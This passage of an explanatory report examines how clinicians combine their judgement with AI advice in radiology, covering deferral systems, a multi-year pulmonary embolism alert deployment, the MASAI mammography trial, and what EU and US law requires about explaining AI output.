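The second arrangement is better when h is greater than r, meaning that a fresh reader is more likely to diagnose a scan correctly than the first reader is to judge correctly whether she or the AI is right. The knee experiment gives a rough estimate of r. If h and p are both about 0.80, the clinician and the AI would disagree on 32% of cases. Radiologists who answered first and then received advice alone reached 84.7% accuracy, so they must have settled about 65% of the disagreements correctly. Having a second clinician with 80% accuracy settle them instead would raise overall accuracy to 89.6%.

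| | Accuracy | Human decisions per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 80% | 100 |
| Clinician first, then advice (r = 0.65) | 84.8% | 200 |
| Second clinician settles disagreements | 89.6% | 132 |

The independence assumption makes the last row too optimistic, because disagreements tend to occur on difficult scans, where the second clinician will also be wrong more often than usual. In *Five Degrees of Separation*, this arrangement was the most accurate for knee MRI (87%), X-rays (89%) and endoscopy (85%). For ECGs, showing the AI's answer first was the most accurate, at 82%.

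The knee radiologists saw the AI's answer only before or after giving their own, so the researchers must have calculated the 87% by combining answers already recorded. The knee and ECG data also seem to be largely the same as in the 2023 paper, so they don't independently confirm that paper's results. The count of 132 decisions leaves out that the hospital needs a second qualified reader for about a third of its scans, and that those patients have to wait for one.

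### Dividing the cases between clinician and AI

A hospital could go further and give each case to either the AI or a clinician. Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz make the economic argument for this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In their experiment, radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The AI was more accurate than almost two-thirds of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average.

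Agarwal and his co-authors attribute this to two mistakes by radiologists. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated the two as independent evidence even though both were based on much the same features of the image.

As an example of the second mistake, suppose half of the patients have pneumonia, and a radiologist and the AI each put the probability for one patient at 70%. If the two opinions were independent, the odds would multiply to (7/3) × (7/3) ≈ 5.4 to 1, and the probability would be 84%. But if both opinions rest on the same white patch, the AI's opinion adds no information, and the probability is still 70%.

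If radiologists can't correct these mistakes, AI advice can make their readings worse on some cases. The best policy is then usually to assign each case to either the AI or a radiologist working alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help. The next table illustrates this with invented figures for 1,000 X-rays, including 600 on which the AI is highly confident.

| | 600 confident cases | 400 other cases | Overall accuracy | X-rays read by a clinician |
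|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 97% | 70% | 86.2% | 0 |
| Clinician alone | 90% | 80% | 86.0% | 1,000 |
| Clinician with AI advice | 93% | 79% | 87.4% | 1,000 |
| AI takes the confident cases | 97% | 80% | 90.2% | 400 |

In this example, clinicians with advice reject too many of the AI's good answers on the 600 and accept a few too many of its bad ones on the 400. Dividing the cases between clinicians and the AI removes both errors. A clinician who weighed the advice perfectly would do at least as well as the division, because she could always copy the AI on the 600 and ignore it on the 400. The case for division therefore depends on how clinicians use advice in practice, and better training or a better explanation could in principle weaken it.

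Deferral systems choose whether the AI or a clinician answers. The simplest use a threshold on the AI's confidence, as in the table. Others learn from past cases that both the AI and clinicians answered, and estimate which is more likely to be right on a new case. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) built one of these, called CoDoC. In a test on existing UK breast screening data, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual double reading without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. A retrospective test like this can't show how clinicians would read if the system sent them only the difficult cases.

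Deferral is the only one of these designs that clearly saves clinicians time, but nobody checks the cases that the AI keeps. Its safety therefore depends on how reliable the AI's confidence is, and some vision–language models have missed every pneumothorax in a test while confidently ruling the condition out. In the invented example, the AI would make 18 errors on its 600 cases. A hospital could have a radiologist check a random tenth of those cases, but those 60 cases would include only about two of the errors, so the hospital might take months to notice that the AI had got worse.

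## What happens in hospitals, and what does the law require?

In almost every experiment so far, clinicians knew that researchers were studying them, and no patient depended on their answers. Only four of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed tested explanations in real or nearly real patient care. Records from hospitals that use AI every day can show what clinicians do after years with the same system, but they seldom show the effect of the explanations, because a hospital normally gives all its radiologists the same display.

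The law also affects what that display contains. EU and US rules mostly require things other than an explanation of the AI system's reasoning, although people often say the law requires one.

### Five years of alerts for blood clots

The largest such record is in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026). It covers 117,063 CT scans of patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism, which 389 radiologists interpreted at eight sites of a large US health system. The sites introduced an AI system between August 2019 and July 2022, and the data run to August 2024.

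When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays an orange alert. The alert includes a preview of the most suspicious image with a heatmap over it. When the AI finds nothing, the scan keeps its place in the queue and gets a grey indicator. The table compares the AI's results with the radiologists' diagnoses, as shares of all scans.

| | Radiologist diagnosed a clot | Radiologist diagnosed no clot |
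|---|---|---|
| **AI detected a clot** | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| **AI detected no clot** | 1.6% | 87.8% |

The average radiologist agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. The same gap can appear when radiologists ignore the AI, so it does not by itself show that they accept negative results more readily, as Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues infer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a clot, and a radiologist correctly diagnoses all 1,000 without looking at the AI's results. The AI finds 92 of the clots and raises 15 false alarms. The two then agree on 92 of the AI's 107 positive results (86%) and 885 of its 893 negative ones (99%). Agreement on negatives is high mainly because most patients have no clot.

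Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year but about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They disagreed with 2–3% of its negative results throughout.

The fall could mean that radiologists learned which flagged patients really had clots and came to trust the AI as much as its accuracy justified. It could also mean that they became complacent and stopped checking the alerts carefully. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes how an expert's early distrust of AI can give way to automation bias as she gets used to the system. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that a hospital's incentives may push radiologists to agree with the AI, since a radiologist who rejects a correct alert may be liable for the missed clot.

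Rejection rates can't distinguish learning from complacency. Suppose 86 of every 100 alerts are right and 14 are false alarms. A radiologist who rejects 30 alerts must be rejecting at least 16 real clots. If she later rejects only 12, the result depends on which 12 they are:

| | Real clots rejected (of 86) | False alarms accepted (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 rejections are false alarms | 0 | 2 |
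| She rejects 12% of alerts at random | About 10 | About 12 |

In the second row, about 12 patients without a clot could receive blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need an independent diagnosis for each disputed scan, for example from a panel of specialists who didn't see the AI's result.

The alerts themselves may also have changed. The rejection rate would fall if the software raised fewer false alarms, or if later sites had patients whose scans were easier to read. If radiologists had accepted 18 more of every 100 alerts and nothing else had changed, the share of scans with a clot diagnosis would have risen by 1.9 percentage points between the first year and the second (0.18 × the 10.66% of scans that the AI flagged). Radiologists diagnosed clots in 10.11% of scans before the AI arrived and 10.25% afterwards, but monthly rates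 varied between 7% and 14%, so a rise of 2 points could easily go unnoticed.

Death rates were about the same before and after the AI arrived, which is only weak reassurance. Suppose the AI had helped radiologists find clots in five more patients per 1,000. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues put the death rate above 30% for untreated clots and below 10% for treated ones, so treating those five patients would prevent about one death per 1,000 patients. About 50 per 1,000 died within 30 days. Even with some 42,000 patients in each period, the comparison could have missed a benefit or harm of one death per 1,000 because of chance variation.

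Rejection rates also varied widely among radiologists. By the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected almost none of the AI's positive results, while those at the 95th percentile rejected about half. Some of this spread must be chance, because the median radiologist read only 5.4 of these scans a month in the AI period, which works out at about seven alerts a year. If every radiologist had the same 16% chance of rejecting any alert, about 9% of those with seven alerts would still reject three or more, and 30% would reject none. Radiologists' experience made no significant difference to how often they agreed with the AI, although more experienced readers had resisted wrong advice better in several reader studies.

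### Did radiologists use the heatmap?

The software recorded when a radiologist moved the cursor over the preview image with the heatmap. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues divided the radiologists into four groups by how often they did this.

| Share of alerts on which radiologists hovered over the preview | Agreement with positive results |
|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 18% | 88% |
| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | 81% |

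They suggest that the first group mostly bypassed the alerts, while the last group examined the evidence closely and found reasons to reject some of them. If so, looking at the heatmap helped radiologists catch false alarms. But a radiologist who already doubts an alert has more reason to look at the preview, so disagreement could have led to the hovering. The study can't show which group was right more often. It also can't show what would have happened without the heatmap, because every positive alert came with one.

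For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after she had opened the scan. The AI therefore worked as a second check during the reading and did little to move urgent patients up the queue. That may be why the average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis didn't fall. It was 3.57 hours before the AI was introduced and 3.72 hours afterwards.

### What the follow-up scans add

Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had AI support, 1,375 had a second scan within 30 days. The second scans might seem to show whether the radiologist or the AI had been right about the first. Judging by the published percentages, only the radiologist had diagnosed a clot on the first scan in 48 of these patients, and only the AI had detected one in 26.

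| First scan | Both found a clot on the second scan | Both found no clot on the second scan |
|---|---|---|
| Only the radiologist diagnosed a clot (48) | 7 (15%) | 26 (54%) |
| Only the AI detected a clot (26) | 8 (31%) | 17 (65%) |

In another 15 of the 48 patients, the radiologist again diagnosed a clot that the AI did not detect.

Treatment can dissolve a clot within weeks, so a second scan may be clear even if the first diagnosis was right. The 54% therefore doesn't mean that radiologists were wrong about half of the clots they diagnosed against the AI's advice. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one again in only 36% of follow-up scans.

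The eight patients in the second row are more worrying because radiologists may have wrongly rejected correct alerts for some of them, although a new clot could also have formed between the scans. Eight patients are too few to estimate how often radiologists make this mistake. Doctors probably ordered second scans mainly for patients who remained unwell, so the eight don't represent everyone whose alert a radiologist rejected.

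### COVID-19 in two emergency departments

Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020), in *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia in the emergency department*, reported a survey from two hospitals in Southern California. The study could not measure whether physicians changed their diagnoses, because nobody recorded what they thought before they saw the AI's output. It therefore doesn't support Ud Din and colleagues' account of the deployment, in which 45 emergency physicians saw AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps and did not change their diagnoses.

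The hospitals introduced the system in March 2020, during the first wave of the pandemic. For each chest X-ray, it produced a second image, a map coloured by the probability of pneumonia at each point. The map came from a network trained to outline disease, and the paper doesn't mention Grad-CAM. The physicians got no separate prediction, so the map was the AI's answer rather than an explanation of it. The developers could have shown a single probability, but chose the map so that physicians would interpret it themselves alongside the patient's other symptoms.

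Over about a month, 24 senior physicians and 21 residents answered three questions about the system for 202 X-rays. They said that the map had contributed to their decisions in 41 cases (20%). In those 41 cases, they could name more than one kind of decision:

| Decision the map contributed to | Cases |
|---|---|
| Treatment plan | 12 |
| Further tests | 11 |
| How long the patient stayed in the department | 11 |
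| Final diagnosis | 6 |
| Whether to admit the patient | 4 |

The map contributed to the final diagnosis in only 3% of all cases, but the other answers suggest that an AI system can affect a patient's care without changing the diagnosis. Several physicians said the map had led them to order a COVID-19 test that came back positive. The answers were self-reported by physicians who chose to respond, and the survey had no question about whether the map had ever misled them. The survey also doesn't show whether a heatmap adds anything to AI advice alone.

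### A screening trial with several changes at once

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial gives much stronger evidence that AI can help in routine care. It randomly assigned women in Sweden's public breast-screening programme to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* explains that the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also gave the radiologists decision support while they read.

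The first analysis covered 80,033 women. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, AI-supported reading found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and the usual reading found 5.1, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.052). The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives the later results:

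| Outcome | AI-supported reading compared with usual reading |
|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women, an increase of 29% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower |
| Interval cancers | 12% lower, not statistically significant |
| Sensitivity | 6.7 points higher, statistically significant |
| Specificity | 98.5% in both groups |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screenings. They matter because finding more cancers at screening helps a woman only if they would otherwise have harmed her, and fewer interval cancers would suggest that screening had caught dangerous tumours earlier. The trial was designed to show that AI support was no worse on this measure, and it did. The 12% drop in interval cancers is encouraging but could be due to chance.

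The trial compares two whole ways of working, so it can't show what the marks and scores contributed. Having fewer radiologists read each examination wouldn't by itself find more cancers, so the gain probably came from the software's marks and scores. A high score may have made the radiologists look harder, or a mark may have drawn their attention to a tumour they would have missed. Researchers could separate these effects by showing some radiologists the score without the marks. But both are part of the AI's answer, so to test what explanations add, researchers would also have to show radiologists an explanation, such as a description of the tumour's margin.

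AI can also help when radiologists don't see its output while they read. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without knowing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a set level, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading, so at least part of AI's benefit in breast screening doesn't depend on how the software presents its answer to the first readers.

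### The EU's AI Act

Ud Din and colleagues write that regulatory frameworks increasingly mandate explainability, but don't name one. They probably mean the EU's AI Act of 2024, which treats most software that analyses medical images as high-risk because EU law already requires an independent body to assess such devices before sale.

Article 13 sets out what a developer must tell the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. Staff must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it could cause harm. They must also describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable". A pneumonia detector that shows a score but no heatmap could probably comply if its instructions explained what the score means, how often the detector is right and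 for which patients it is less accurate.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A radiologist must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it in any particular case. The design must also help her stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. The article mentions interpretation tools as one thing to take into account, but doesn't require heatmaps or any other method. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

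Clinicians who know about automation bias may still be prone to it. Similarly, radiologists' scepticism about AI advice didn't make them more accurate in Gaube's first experiment. A developer could better serve the purpose of Article 14 by testing whether radiologists overrule the system's wrong answers, though the article doesn't explicitly require this.

Article 86 of the Act gives a person the right to ask the organisation that made a decision about her to explain what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision must have legal effects or affect her to a similar degree, and she must believe that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only to systems listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Software that reads scans is normally high-risk because it is a medical device, a category that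 comes under Annex I, so Article 86 does not apply to it, even though a missed cancer might meet the other conditions.

Software that moves an emergency patient's scan up the queue could arguably be an exception, because Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients. But that phrase more naturally describes systems that decide which patient a doctor sees first. Where Article 86 applies, the hospital has to explain its decision and the AI's part in it. It might be enough to say "The software flagged a clot, and the radiologist confirmed it on the scan", without explaining how the network detected the clot.

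None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. No court has therefore had to decide how much explanation Article 13 requires from an imaging system. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 to regulate AI in medical devices mainly through the medical device rules. If that proposal becomes law, Articles 13 and 14 may never apply directly to these devices.

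The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, comes closer to a right to know how a system reached its answer. People subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a credit-scoring case that they must receive an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that giving them a complex formula is not enough.

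This right usually won't help a patient whose radiologist made the final decision. It could matter if a hospital let the AI clear some scans alone, as some proposals for dividing cases between clinicians and AI would. The boundary between these two situations is uncertain, because the court held in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A patient might argue the same about AI alerts that a radiologist always accepts.

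### The rules in the United States

US law gives some developers a reason to explain their software's advice, but this doesn't help those whose software reads scans. In 2016, Congress exempted certain decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The software must meet four conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or certain other signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records.
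- It supports a health professional's decision or gives her recommendations.
- It lets her review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The fourth condition is the closest these rules come to requiring an explanation. The FDA's guidance on decision support, revised in January 2026, recommends a plain-language account of the data and methods behind the software's recommendation. But software must meet all four conditions to be exempt from regulation as a device, and a system that analyses X-rays fails the first, however well its output is explained. Its developer must satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective, and a heatmap cannot replace evidence of performance. This is close to the argument that validation is a better basis for trust than explanation.

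Software that works only from a radiologist's written findings, as GPT-4.1 did in Schramm's experiment, might pass the first condition. If a company sold such software, whether it counted as a regulated device could depend on how well radiologists could review the basis for its suggestions. Written reasons might seem to provide that basis even when they don't reflect how the model reached its answer. The company might do better to cite published criteria that radiologists can compare with the patient's findings.

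In 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published transparency principles for software that is a medical device. These nonbinding principles recommend telling users about a device's intended use, development, performance and limitations, and about its logic when that information is available. A developer who can't explain how a deep network detects a clot can still follow them by reporting how often it misses clots and in which patients.
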